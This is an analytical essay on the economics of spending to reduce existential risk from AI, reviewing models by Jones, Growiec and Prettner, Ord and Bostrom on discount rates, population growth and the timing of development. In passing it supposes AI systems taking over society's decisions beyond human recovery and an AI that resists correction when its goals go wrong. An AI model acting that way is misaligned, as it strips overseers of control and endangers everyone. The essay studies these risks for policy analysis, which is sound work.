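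The cause is the length of the model's period. When Jones calculates how effective spending is, he defines income as ten years of GDP, so one year's GDP is a tenth of income. But when he values a life, he measures its value in units of one year's consumption. His equation therefore counts only one year of sacrifice when people make ten years of it.

If we measure both sides in single years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only 42 cents' worth of safety for living people, so the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's 15.8 percent would be correct for a risk of 10 percent rather than 1 percent. For a risk of 5 percent, the best amount would be 8.3 percent of GDP. The simulations use the same equation, and a rough recalculation suggests that only about one run in six would justify any spending for living people alone.

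Later versions of the paper keep the original figures. The published chapter, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), has almost the same abstract as the working paper, except that the danger now comes "over the next decade or two". The introduction to the same volume, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, gives the baseline as around 16 percent.

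Jones also has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on this equation. At 10 million dollars per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about 85,000 dollars). Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. The arithmetic is right, but it gives the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk, and removing only part of the risk is worth less.

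In a 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones said that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or 100 billion dollars, on safety is easy to justify. On his baseline assumptions, that sum would lower the risk by about 1 in 87,000. If the danger is immediate, this is enough to break even at a δ of 1 percent, which requires a reduction of 1 in 127,000. It is not enough at 3 percent, which requires 1 in 56,000, or when only living people are counted. If the initial risk were 5 percent, the same spending would lower it by about 1 in 17,000 and would break even in all three cases.

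Jones mentions a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those figures would still support his conclusion about living people if most of the risk fell within the next decade or so, but the survey's questions were not limited to that period.

### Why δ hardly matters for living people

Jones uses a discount rate, δ, of about 1 percent a year, but it has little effect on his main result. He values a life at 10 million dollars, which already reflects how people value their own later years, so changing δ doesn't change that figure. The discount rate applies only to the ten years before the danger arrives.

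Over ten years, the discount factor is 0.99 at a δ of 0.1 percent, 0.90 at 1 percent and 0.74 at 3 percent. In Jones's equation, optimal spending at these rates is 16.8, 15.8 and 13.7 percent of GDP. With the units matched, the first dollar buys 46, 42 or 35 cents' worth of safety, so optimal spending is zero at all three rates. Halving the value of a life has a larger effect than any of these changes in δ.

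Jones suggests using the same discount factor to allow for other dangers, such as nuclear war or an asteroid. This makes little difference over ten years, because even Ord's estimate of a one in six risk per century amounts to less than 2 percent in a decade.

### Adding one more generation

When Jones adds one further generation, which he values at twice the present one, optimal spending in his equation rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. In the simulations, average optimal spending rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the share of runs where it is optimal to spend nothing falls from 33 to 15 percent.

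The figure of 29.5 percent is slightly higher than the 27.4 percent that exactly tripling the stakes would give. Jones reduces the value of present lives because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives, but he does not reduce the value of the next generation's lives, so the stakes grow by a factor of about 3.7.

Jones doesn't derive the weight of this generation from a discount rate, but we can infer an equivalent rate. Exact tripling corresponds to a δ of about 1.1 percent, or 1.35 percent with 30-year generations. The factor of 3.7 corresponds to about 0.8 percent, or 1.1 percent with 30-year generations.

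The extra generation matters more once the units match, because it raises the best spending from zero to about 5 percent of GDP a year. The first dollar now buys about 1.55 dollars' worth of safety. In the simulations, the share of runs in which some spending is justified would rise from about one in six to a little under half. Jones presents concern for future people as a reason to spend even more than self-interest justifies, but on his baseline assumptions, with the units matched, self-interest alone justifies no spending.

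### The lowest risk that justifies any spending

If the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either, because returns diminish. Jones uses this to find when the best budget is zero. His approximate condition is

effectiveness × T × willingness to pay < 1

where effectiveness is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes, and willingness to pay is the value of removing all of it, in years of income. In the baseline these are 0.5 and 0.6, and T is 10, so the product is 3 and some spending is worthwhile.

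Willingness to pay is proportional to the initial risk, so a risk one-third of the baseline would bring the product down to 1. The lowest risk that justifies spending is therefore about 0.33 percent when only living people count. Counting later generations multiplies willingness to pay by M, which divides this threshold by M. The threshold falls to 0.20 percent when δ is 3 percent (where M is 1.7), 0.09 percent when δ is 1 percent, and 0.01 percent when δ is 0.1 percent.

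These thresholds have the same unit mismatch as the spending figures. With the units matched, T drops out of the condition, and the baseline product is 0.3 instead of 3. Jones's approximation also slightly understates how effective the first dollar is. The table uses the exact solution, which lowers his threshold for living people from 0.33 to 0.24 percent. It keeps his ten-year discount factor of 0.90, so that only M changes.

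| Whose welfare counts | M | Lowest risk, Jones's units | Best yearly spending at a 1% risk, Jones's units | Lowest risk, units matched | Best yearly spending at a 1% risk, units matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 1 | 0.24% | 15.8% of GDP | 2.4% | nothing |
| All generations, δ = 3% | 1.7 | 0.14% | 21% | 1.4% | nothing |
| All generations, δ = 1% | 3.9 | 0.06% | 30% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
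| All generations, δ = 0.1% | 33.8 | 0.007% | 51% | 0.07% | 29% |

The threshold is inversely proportional to M because it depends only on the first dollar spent. That dollar removes a fixed fraction of the risk, so its value is proportional to the risk multiplied by M. If M doubles, the first dollar is worth spending at half the risk.

The best budget depends on how effective the last dollar is, so if M doubles, people should keep spending until the last dollar is about half as effective as before. In Jones's baseline, that takes additional spending equal to one year's GDP, or 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years, and another doubling would add the same amount. The best increase is smaller than this, because people who have already cut their consumption find further cuts more painful. Lowering δ from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes the future almost nine times as valuable, but in Jones's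 equation spending rises only from 30 to 51 percent of GDP.

The effect of δ therefore depends on how close the risk is to the threshold. At a 1 percent risk with the units matched, spending is worthwhile only if δ is below about 1.8 percent. At a 5 percent risk, spending is worthwhile at every δ, and δ affects only the amount, which ranges from about 8 percent of GDP if only living people count to 45 percent if δ is 0.1 percent.

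### How much safety a dollar buys

Jones chose his effectiveness figure for illustration. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the probability of a catastrophe. Gan's own model relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its example of full-speed development, the group puts the probability of losing control of AI at 75 percent.

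The effects in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) are much larger than those in Jones's model. The paper considers moving computing power from an AI company's customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during an 18-month period, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. In Jones's baseline, even unlimited spending lowers the probability by at most half a percentage point. A disagreement this large matters more than the choice between a δ of 1 and 3 percent, and neither model contains evidence that could settle it.

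The result also depends on the shape of Jones's curve. In his baseline, the first dollar is only about 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar in the first year's worth of GDP. The ratio would probably be higher if a few cheap measures, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, could remove much of the risk. A curve that was steeper at the start could justify spending billions of dollars on behalf of living people even at a 1 percent risk, but still not several percent of GDP.

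Lashkari doubts that we can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*, writing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. Reducing the risk would then also mean giving up some of AI's benefits during the delay. Jones leaves out this loss because he assumes that AI will be developed anyway and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

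Lashkari also questions the probabilities. Experts may misjudge small risks, and he quotes critics who think the survey's questions were framed to encourage worry. He suggests that people who don't trust any single estimate might choose the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible one. This supports spending more if the least favourable estimate is a high risk that money can reduce, but less if it is that money would achieve almost nothing. Lashkari adds that a society can learn about the danger over time, whereas Jones's model fixes a single level of spending in advance.

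*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering what it would gain from harming or helping them. If such a system had good reason to keep people alive, the initial risk in Jones's model would be lower. The rest of the model would still apply, but the optimal amount of spending could fall to zero.

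### Is extinction as bad as everyone dying separately?

Jones values the loss of the present population by adding up what each person would pay to avoid their own death. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. He also points to catastrophes that might kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of political power. The value of a statistical life does not measure how bad those would be.

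Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses asteroid defence to examine what governments have paid to prevent extinction. She estimates that the United States has spent at most 3 billion dollars on it since 2015 and that this halved the risk. Over ten years, the probability that an asteroid kills the American population fell by about 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly 0.75 million dollars each. This is a tenth of the 7.5 million dollars per life that Jones uses after allowing for the ten-year wait.

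If 0.75 million dollars were the right value, the lowest AI risk that justifies spending would be ten times as high, or about 24 percent for living people with the units matched. But the asteroid budget may only show that governments spend too little. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, and warns that this would be even harder for AI because the probability is disputed.

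The asteroid budget also doesn't show how much weight Americans give to later generations, because it reflects the value of a life and M together, and we can't work out one without assuming the other. More than half of the risk in Chevalier's estimate comes from asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, and preventing those impacts protects future people as well. If voters cared about future people, the implied value of each present life would be even lower than $0.75 million.

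Chevalier also points out that countries can benefit from safety work that others pay for. For example, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and most other countries spend almost nothing. Jones's model, by contrast, has a single decision-maker who pays the whole cost and receives the whole benefit. A government that counts only its own citizens will ignore most of the lives its spending protects, in present and later generations.

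## Delayed catastrophes and growing populations

If the catastrophe would happen immediately and the population stays constant, M is about 20 times as large at a δ of 0.1 percent as at 3 percent. If the catastrophe is centuries away, that ratio can reach the millions. If the population keeps growing, the future can have infinite value at one δ and be worth only a few decades at another.

### A catastrophe that spares the present generation

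An AI catastrophe might come long after the decisions that cause it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, revised April 2026) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over society's important decisions and people can't regain control. If the systems' goals conflict with human survival, extinction may follow immediately. But the systems might also look after people well for decades, until a new technology lets them stop providing something their designers forgot to specify, such as fresh water. Rapid growth might gradually create dangers that the systems weren't designed to detect. Or the systems might stop working after everyone has forgotten how to run the economy without them.

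If extinction would come T years from now, preventing it saves only the years after T. At a constant population, those years are worth

e^(−δT)/δ years at full weight

If extinction is 500 years away, the discounted value of all the years after it is 607 years at a δ of 0.1 percent, 0.67 years at 1 percent, and 0.00001 years, or about five minutes, at 3 percent. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, gives the example of a 5 percent rate, at which one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

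The table shows how much spending $100 billion today would have to lower the probability of extinction to break even. The last column compares the value of preventing extinction, measured in present generations, at the lowest and highest rates.

| When extinction would come | Break-even at δ = 0.1% | At 1% | At 3% | Value at 0.1% divided by value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 127,000 | 1 in 56,000 | 20 |
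| In 50 years | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 86 |
| In 100 years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 365 |
| In 200 years | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 140 | 6,600 |
| In 500 years | 1 in 680,000 | 1 in 860 | never | 40 million |

In the bottom row, at 3 percent, even a programme that turns certain extinction into certain survival is worth at most 1.7 billion dollars to the United States, or about 5 dollars per person, so it would not justify a cost of 100 billion dollars.

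The rate matters so much here because a catastrophe in 2500 would kill nobody now alive. The present generation keeps M from falling below 1, and without it the value of preventing the catastrophe can shrink to almost nothing.

Delay also changes which disagreements are important. Raising δ from 3 to 3.1 percent lowers M by only 2 percent, but it lowers the value of preventing an extinction 100 years away by 11 percent.

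All of this assumes we have to pay now. If people in 2400 could prevent an extinction in 2500 just as cheaply, we could leave the job to them at any value of δ. The case for paying early depends on the decision being irreversible, as the AI takeover is in Growiec and Prettner's scenarios.

### When the population grows

Suppose the population grows by n percent a year. After t years there are e^(nt) times as many people, and the welfare of each counts for e^(−δt) as much. The two effects combine into e^(−(δ−n)t), so an endless future is worth

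1/(δ − n) years

of the current population's welfare, as long as δ is greater than n. If n equals or exceeds δ, each year counts for at least as much as the year before, and the total has no limit.

| Population | Whole future at δ = 0.1%, in years | At 1% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,000 | 100 | 33 |
| Grows by 0.5% a year forever | no limit | 200 | 40 |
| Grows by 0.5% for 1,000 years, then stays constant | 68,000 | 199 | 40 |
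| Grows by 0.5% for 100 years, then stays constant | 1,615 | 139 | 39 |
| Shrinks by 0.5% a year forever | 167 | 67 | 29 |

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the world population's current growth rate as 0.85 percent a year and its highest recorded rate as 2.09 percent. If growth continued forever at the current rate, the future would be worth 667 years at a δ of 1 percent. At the record rate, the future's value would be infinite at a δ of 1 percent and 110 years even at 3 percent.

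Neither growth rate can last. Even 0.5 percent a year would put about 180 people on every square metre of land within 3,000 years, and the same article cites a forecast that gives an 88 percent chance of population growth ending this century. The infinite value in the table therefore reflects the formula's assumption of endless growth more than what the future is worth. If growth ends, the sum at a pure time preference of 0.1 percent is finite, but it is 42 times as large when growth lasts a thousand years as when it lasts a hundred. At 3 percent, the end date makes almost no difference.

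Without discounting, even very slow population growth can dominate the result. The article estimates the value of halving the risk of extinction from human causes over the next century. Its baseline assumes a constant population, no discounting and a horizon of 1.6 million years. Population growth above 0.1 percent a year made the totals too large to compute, so the article tests 0.001 percent instead, which still multiplies the population by about 9 million over the full period.

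Permanent decline is no more realistic as a forecast. If the population shrank by 0.5 percent a year, it would fall from today's 8.2 billion to only 17 people after 4,000 years, which amounts to extinction. Such a decline removes five sixths of the value of preventing an AI catastrophe for someone with a δ of 0.1 percent, and about a seventh for someone with a δ of 3 percent.

To convert these totals into M, we also have to let the present generation grow or shrink over its 30 years. At a δ of 1 percent, M is 7.2 with growth of 0.5 percent and 2.8 with a decline of 0.5 percent, compared with 3.9 for a constant population. The break-even for 100 billion dollars spent against an immediate risk is 1 in 237,000 with growth and 1 in 91,000 with decline.

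Whether population growth should count is an ethical question. Growiec and Prettner distinguish a "Benthamite" planner, who adds up everyone's welfare, from a "Millian" one, who cares about the average. Doubling the population doubles the value of a year for the first planner and leaves it unchanged for the second. They also allow for views in between by giving population size a weight ν (nu) from 0 (Millian) to 1 (Benthamite). The planner then discounts at δ − νn, so a planner with ν = 0.5 subtracts half of the population growth rate n from δ.

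### A planner who can pay for safety every year

Growiec and Prettner use this framework to ask how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to avoid extinction. The planner maximises

∫₀^∞ e^(−δt) × S(t) × u(C(t)) dt

where S(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive at time t, and u(C(t)) is the welfare that people get from their consumption. Time starts when AI takes over. The paper tries discount rates of 0.2, 1, 3 and 5 percent a year. If the population is constant, we can read these as values of δ.

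Welfare depends on consumption through η, the elasticity from the Ramsey rule:

u(C) = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

and when η is 1 it becomes the logarithm of C. Consumption is measured in multiples of a subsistence level, at which welfare is zero. Death also counts as zero.

For the payments, Growiec and Prettner use logarithmic utility. They compare a world with a dangerous AI to one where the AI is certain to be safe, and find the share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to have the safe one. (The printed formula compares the dangerous world with one that has no AI takeover, but the published numbers fit only the comparison with safe AI.)

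| Danger avoided | Yearly growth | Share of consumption at a 0.2% rate | At 1% | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction in 100 years | 5% | almost 100% | 99.95% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 percent risk of immediate extinction | 5% | 97% | 79% | 71% | 69% |
| Certain extinction in 100 years | 30% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 92% | 27% |
| 10 percent risk of immediate extinction | 30% | almost 100% | 98% | 87% | 81% |

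If the rate of pure time preference is 5 percent and growth is 5 percent, the planner would pay six times as much to avoid a one in ten chance of extinction today as to avoid certain extinction in a century. If the rate of pure time preference is 1 percent, the certain extinction is worse.

The contrast arises because people start paying now to avoid extinction in 100 years, so the early payments keep their full weight while the benefits are discounted over at least a century. The discount factor for that century is 0.82 at a rate of 0.2 percent, 0.37 at 1 percent, 0.05 at 3 percent and 0.007 at 5 percent.

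With an immediate risk, the payments and benefits both start now and continue forever, so a higher rate of pure time preference reduces their values almost equally. If consumption never grew, the planner would pay about 66 percent at every rate. The share varies from 97 to 69 percent in the table only because extinction would also deprive people of higher consumption later, which a patient planner weights more heavily.

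This differs from the break-even for 100 billion dollars, which the present generation pays once. A single payment doesn't shrink when δ rises, so M has its full effect even if the danger is immediate. The second row of the table shows that the discount rate is unimportant for immediate risks under a permanent tax, but that conclusion doesn't extend to a one-off programme.

Delayed risks can also come on top of immediate ones. Suppose there is a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, a 10 percent risk of extinction 50 years later. With growth of 5 percent, adding the second risk raises the payment from 79 to 92 percent of consumption when the rate of pure time preference is 1 percent, but only from 69 to 72 percent when it is 5 percent.

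Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They write that the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption even on the estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe below 0.01 percent. But the 10 percent applies only after AI has taken over, which has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in the paper's illustration of LeCun's view. Allowing for that chance lowers the payment to roughly 0.1 percent of consumption.

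That would still be tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide, while the paper puts spending on catastrophic AI risk in 2020 at about $50 million. However, all these valuations are for removing the whole risk, and the model does not estimate what safety research can achieve.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

The same planner can also decide whether to accept the AI at all. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and AI poses no danger. A takeover leads either to immediate human extinction or to much faster growth forever. The planner can't build a safer system later.

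With logarithmic utility and growth of 5 percent, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 45 percent when the rate of pure time preference is 0.2 percent to 21 percent at 1 percent, 9 percent at 3 percent and 6 percent at 5 percent. A more patient planner accepts more risk, which seems backwards because extinction is also worse for a patient planner.

Lowering the discount rate raises the value of survival, but it raises the value of faster growth by even more, because the gains from growth come late. After a century, consumption is 148 times today's level if it grows by 5 percent a year and about 6 times if it grows by 1.75 percent. Under logarithmic utility, the welfare gap between these two futures widens indefinitely.

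The result changes when welfare has an upper limit, as it does when η is above 1. Growiec and Prettner prefer such values because most empirical estimates support them. Their baseline has an η of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent after the takeover. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028 percent, by putting a percent sign after the decimal fraction 0.0028.)

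| Utility and growth after the takeover | Highest acceptable risk at a 0.2% rate | At 1% | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 5% growth | 45% | 21% | 9% | 6% |
| Logarithmic, 30% growth | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| η = 1.5, 30% growth | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| η = 2, 30% growth | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

In the last two rows, patience makes the planner more cautious. When welfare has an upper limit, ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to it too, so AI offers only the temporary gain of getting there sooner, at the risk of a permanent loss from extinction. Jones finds the same pattern in a similar model, where the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate, net of population growth, approaches zero, even if AI would make consumption infinite immediately.

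If η is below 1, the sum can become infinite, as it can with population growth. Welfare eventually grows at (1 − η) times the growth rate of consumption, and the sum is finite only if the discount rate is higher than that. If η is 0.7 and consumption grows by 30 percent a year, welfare grows by 9 percent a year, which exceeds all four discount rates. At discount rates of 1 percent or more, the planner would therefore accept any risk short of certain extinction. At 0.2 percent, even the future without a takeover has infinite value, so the model can't compare the two.

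The 0.28 percent figure depends heavily on where the paper sets the subsistence level. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need for life to be better than death. At an η of 1.5, they already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible welfare, so even enormous wealth can add almost nothing to their welfare.

This calibration also makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Jones estimates about six times, based on the value of a statistical life. With Jones's figure and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent in the baseline, and from 45 to 59 percent in the logarithmic version. A limit on welfare still lowers the acceptable risk, but by a factor of about 4 instead of 160.

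### How long the planner would want to survive

The paper also calculates how long guaranteed extinction would have to be delayed for the planner to accept it in exchange for faster growth. In the baseline, the required delay is 196 years after the takeover. With the same utility and growth, it is 3,567 years at a pure time preference rate of 0.2 percent, 613 years at 1 percent and 118 years at 5 percent. With logarithmic utility and growth of 5 percent, the planner accepts shorter delays: 754 years at 0.2 percent, 209 at 1 percent, 92 at 3 percent and 63 at 5 percent.

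Delay makes smaller risks more acceptable too. Suppose there is a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction, plus a risk of extinction 50 years after the takeover because the AI starts out well but resists correction when its goals go wrong. In the baseline, the planner accepts a delayed risk of up to 1.2 percent. This is more than four times the limit for immediate extinction, because discounting at 3 percent for 50 years divides the loss by about 4.5. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the limit is 3.3 percent. With a rate of 0.2 percent, it is only 0.08 percent, almost the same as for immediate extinction.

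A danger that grows with the economy is both delayed and persistent. If the yearly probability of extinction keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the baseline planner never accepts the AI. If the probability levels off, the planner accepts a maximum of about 1 in 11,000 a year. With pure time preference of 0.2 percent, that maximum is about 1 in 625,000, because a patient planner gives weight to many more years in which extinction could occur.

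### A 3 percent rate that already includes population growth

Growiec and Prettner leave population size out of their formula. Taken literally, the formula describes a planner who cares about average welfare and discounts it at δ. But they describe the 3 percent in their baseline as a rate for the Benthamite planner, with population growth already subtracted. On that reading, the 3 percent is δ − n, where n is the rate of population growth. If the population grows by 0.85 percent a year, the pure rate δ is 3.85 percent.

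A net rate lets planners use the same tables whether they care about total welfare, average welfare or something in between. Each planner subtracts the appropriate amount of population growth and finds the right column. This works only if the population grows at a constant rate and the AI doesn't affect that rate.

The rate can also include things that are not pure time preference, such as the extinction hazard from causes other than AI. According to the paper, these may also include short-sightedness or fear of death and extinction, whose effect on patience Growiec and Prettner examine in a separate paper.

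So we can't choose among their columns by δ alone. Someone who cares about total welfare and has a δ of 1.05 percent belongs in the column for 0.2 percent if they expect population growth of 0.85 percent forever, but close to the column for 1 percent if they expect a constant population.

The adjustment matters most for delayed catastrophes. With logarithmic utility, 5 percent growth in consumption, a constant population and a δ of 3 percent, a planner would pay 58 percent of consumption every year to avoid certain extinction in a century. Population growth of 0.85 percent a year would lower the net rate to 2.15 percent and raise the payment to 88 percent, while a decline of 0.5 percent a year would raise the net rate to 3.5 percent and lower the payment to 40 percent.

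## When the gains from AI also last

In the cases so far, caution has cost money now and protected people later. But caution can also cause lasting losses, because a country that refuses to build a powerful AI system gives up whatever the system would have done for people, perhaps for as long as humanity exists. The losses and the protection then both extend into the distant future, and δ can drop out of the comparison.

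### A gamble that breaks even at every rate

Suppose AI would multiply everyone's welfare by k, at every future date, but humanity would survive its development only with probability s. Let V be the value of the whole future without AI:

V = ∫₀^∞ d(t) × n(t) × u(t) dt

Here n(t) is the number of people alive at time t, u(t) is the welfare of an average person, and d(t) is the discount factor, e^(−δt) at a constant rate. Multiplying u(t) by k at every date multiplies the whole sum by k. Extinction makes it zero. Developing the AI is therefore worth s × k × V, and never developing it is worth V. The two are equal when

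s = 1/k

V cancels out, so the break-even risk does not depend on δ. That risk is a 50 percent chance of extinction if AI would double welfare, and 90 percent if it would make life ten times better. Someone with an M of 34 would accept the same gambles as someone with an M of 1.7, because M multiplies the possible gains and losses equally.

Ord, who derived this result in 2024, thinks it is in some ways obvious, because calling a life twice as good arguably means that one would take a 50 percent chance of death to get it. He still finds it "a little disconcerting" that a tenfold improvement would be worth a 90 percent chance of extinction.

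He was generalising a model from Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (released in 2023 and published in 2024). In its simplest version, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and adds a 1 percent risk of extinction. All the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors' consumption then stays constant forever. Both the value of another year's growth and the value of the lives at risk are proportional to 1/δ, so δ does not affect how long the AI should be used.

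With logarithmic utility, Jones finds that the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction reaches about one in three. Welfare rises much less, from 6 to 10 in the model's units, so k is only 1.67. By Ord's formula, a gain of that size would break even at a risk of 40 percent. The best choice carries less risk than that because, after 40 years, each further year adds more risk than its growth is worth.

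If the extinction risk is 2 percent per year of use instead of 1, the best choice is not to use the AI at all. If η is 2, so that extra consumption loses its value faster, the best choice is four and a half years of use, with a total risk of 4 percent. Welfare then has an upper limit only a sixth above today's level, so even infinite consumption could not justify a risk above 14 percent. People who agree on Ord's formula can therefore disagree about the gamble if they disagree about k.

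### When the rate comes back

Ord's result holds however δ, population and other extinction risks vary over time, as long as developing the AI doesn't change these patterns and the total value of the future is finite. It holds whether we add up everyone's welfare or take the average at each date. But AI has to raise welfare by the same factor at all times, and the extra risk has to come at the start.

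Real benefits might not follow that pattern. For instance, AI might protect humanity from other dangers, which would matter most to people who care about the distant future. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction for four kinds of benefit, assuming in each case that AI brings only that kind.

| What AI does if it goes well | δ = 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles welfare at every date | 50% | 50% | 50% |
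| Ends all other extinction risk, otherwise one in six per century | 65% | 15% | 6% |
| Doubles lifespans from 100 to 200 years, with births unchanged | 49% | 39% | 24% |
| Makes consumption infinite at once, when it would otherwise grow by 2% a year (η = 2) | 0.7% | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The lifespan example comes from Jones, who calculated 50 percent without discounting. Discounting lowers the figure because the population takes a century to double, as people who would have died stay alive. In the last row, δ has the opposite effect because the AI's advantage is only temporary. The effect was also reversed for Growiec and Prettner's planner when welfare had an upper limit.

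### Why "now or never" is rarely the choice

Ord's formula gives the highest risk we should accept if the only alternative is to go without AI forever. He compares this to someone dying of thirst, who might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, though that isn't a good price if a nearby shop sells bottles for a dollar. He adds that most of the prominent people worried about extinction from AI want developers to go more slowly and carefully, not to give up AI.

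Jones leaves this option out of his model but mentions it in his conclusion. It may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further, and only then ask whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

Suppose we can develop the AI now, with survival probability s, or T years from now, with a higher survival probability s′. Population and welfare per person stay constant until then. Developing it now is worth s × k × V, as before. If we wait, we first get T years at today's level of welfare, which are worth (1 − e^(−δT)) × V. The future after that is worth e^(−δT) × s′ × k × V. Dividing everything by V, the two options are equal when

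1 − e^(−δT) + e^(−δT) × s′ × k = s × k

and solving for the improvement in survival gives

s′ − s = (s − 1/k) × (e^(δT) − 1)

The first factor measures how good the gamble already is. If s is below 1/k, the factor is negative and developing the AI now would be worse than never developing it, so waiting is better even if safety doesn't improve. The second factor measures the loss from delay, which is close to δ × T for short delays. When δ is 1 percent, an endless future is worth 100 undiscounted years, so starting the better future a year late loses about a hundredth of its value.

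Take a risk of 10 percent and a tenfold gain in welfare, so that s is 0.9 and k is 10.

| δ | Extra survival needed to justify waiting 1 year | To justify waiting 10 years | Longest delay worth accepting to remove the whole risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08 percentage points | 0.8 points | 118 years |
| 1% | 0.8 points | 8.4 points | 12 years |
| 3% | 2.4 points | 28 points (impossible) | 4 years |

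At a pure time preference rate of 3 percent a year, no amount of safety work could justify a ten-year wait, because there are only 10 percentage points of risk to remove. Even a one-year wait would have to remove about a quarter of that risk. At 0.1 percent, removing less than a hundredth of it would justify a one-year wait.

Raising δ from 0.1 to 3 percent therefore raises the risk reduction required to justify a delay about thirtyfold, nearly in proportion. For the 100 billion dollars spent now, the same change raised the required reduction twentyfold, and the lives of the present generation kept it from rising above 1 in 33,000. The requirement for a delay has no such ceiling and keeps growing with δ until it exceeds the whole risk.

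The size of the gain matters less. If AI would only double welfare, all the required improvements are half as large. If k is unlimited, a one-year wait at 1 percent requires an improvement of 0.9 points instead of 0.8.

Other extinction risks make waiting harder to justify if developing the AI wouldn't change them, because they add to δ in the formula. A background risk of one in six per century raises the requirement for a one-year wait from 0.08 to 0.23 points at a δ of 0.1 percent, but only from 2.4 to 2.6 points at 3 percent. Population growth lowers the requirement. With growth of 0.5 percent a year and a δ of 1 percent, a one-year wait requires only 0.4 points.

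As δ approaches zero, so does the required improvement, and a very long delay is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk only slightly. Bostrom similarly argued in a 2003 paper that very long delays in developing technology could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced existential risk. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, he reaches very different conclusions because he considers what would be best for people who are already alive.

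### Waiting when only living people count

Living people can't wait indefinitely, because they die. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, and about 170,000 people die each day.

He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, which he represents as a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly chance of dying falls to about 0.07 percent, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying is below 97 percent. This is Ord's formula with k equal to 1,400/40, or 35.

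But most of the extra years come long after the launch, so δ doesn't cancel. A person with a yearly chance of death m has a discounted life expectancy of 1/(m + δ) years, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 93 percent at a δ of 0.1 percent to 69 percent at 1 percent and 44 percent at 3 percent.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best time to wait is

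T = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + δ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk if we launched today, r is the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows some of Bostrom's results when life after the launch is longer but no better.

| Risk today | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait, no discounting | δ = 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
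|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 50% | none | none | none | never launch | never launch |
| 50% | 1% | none | 3 years | 29 years | 56 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |

The choice of δ hardly matters when safety work is fast, because most of the risk disappears within a few years and there is little reason to wait longer. If safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, the best wait ranges from zero to half a century, depending on δ.

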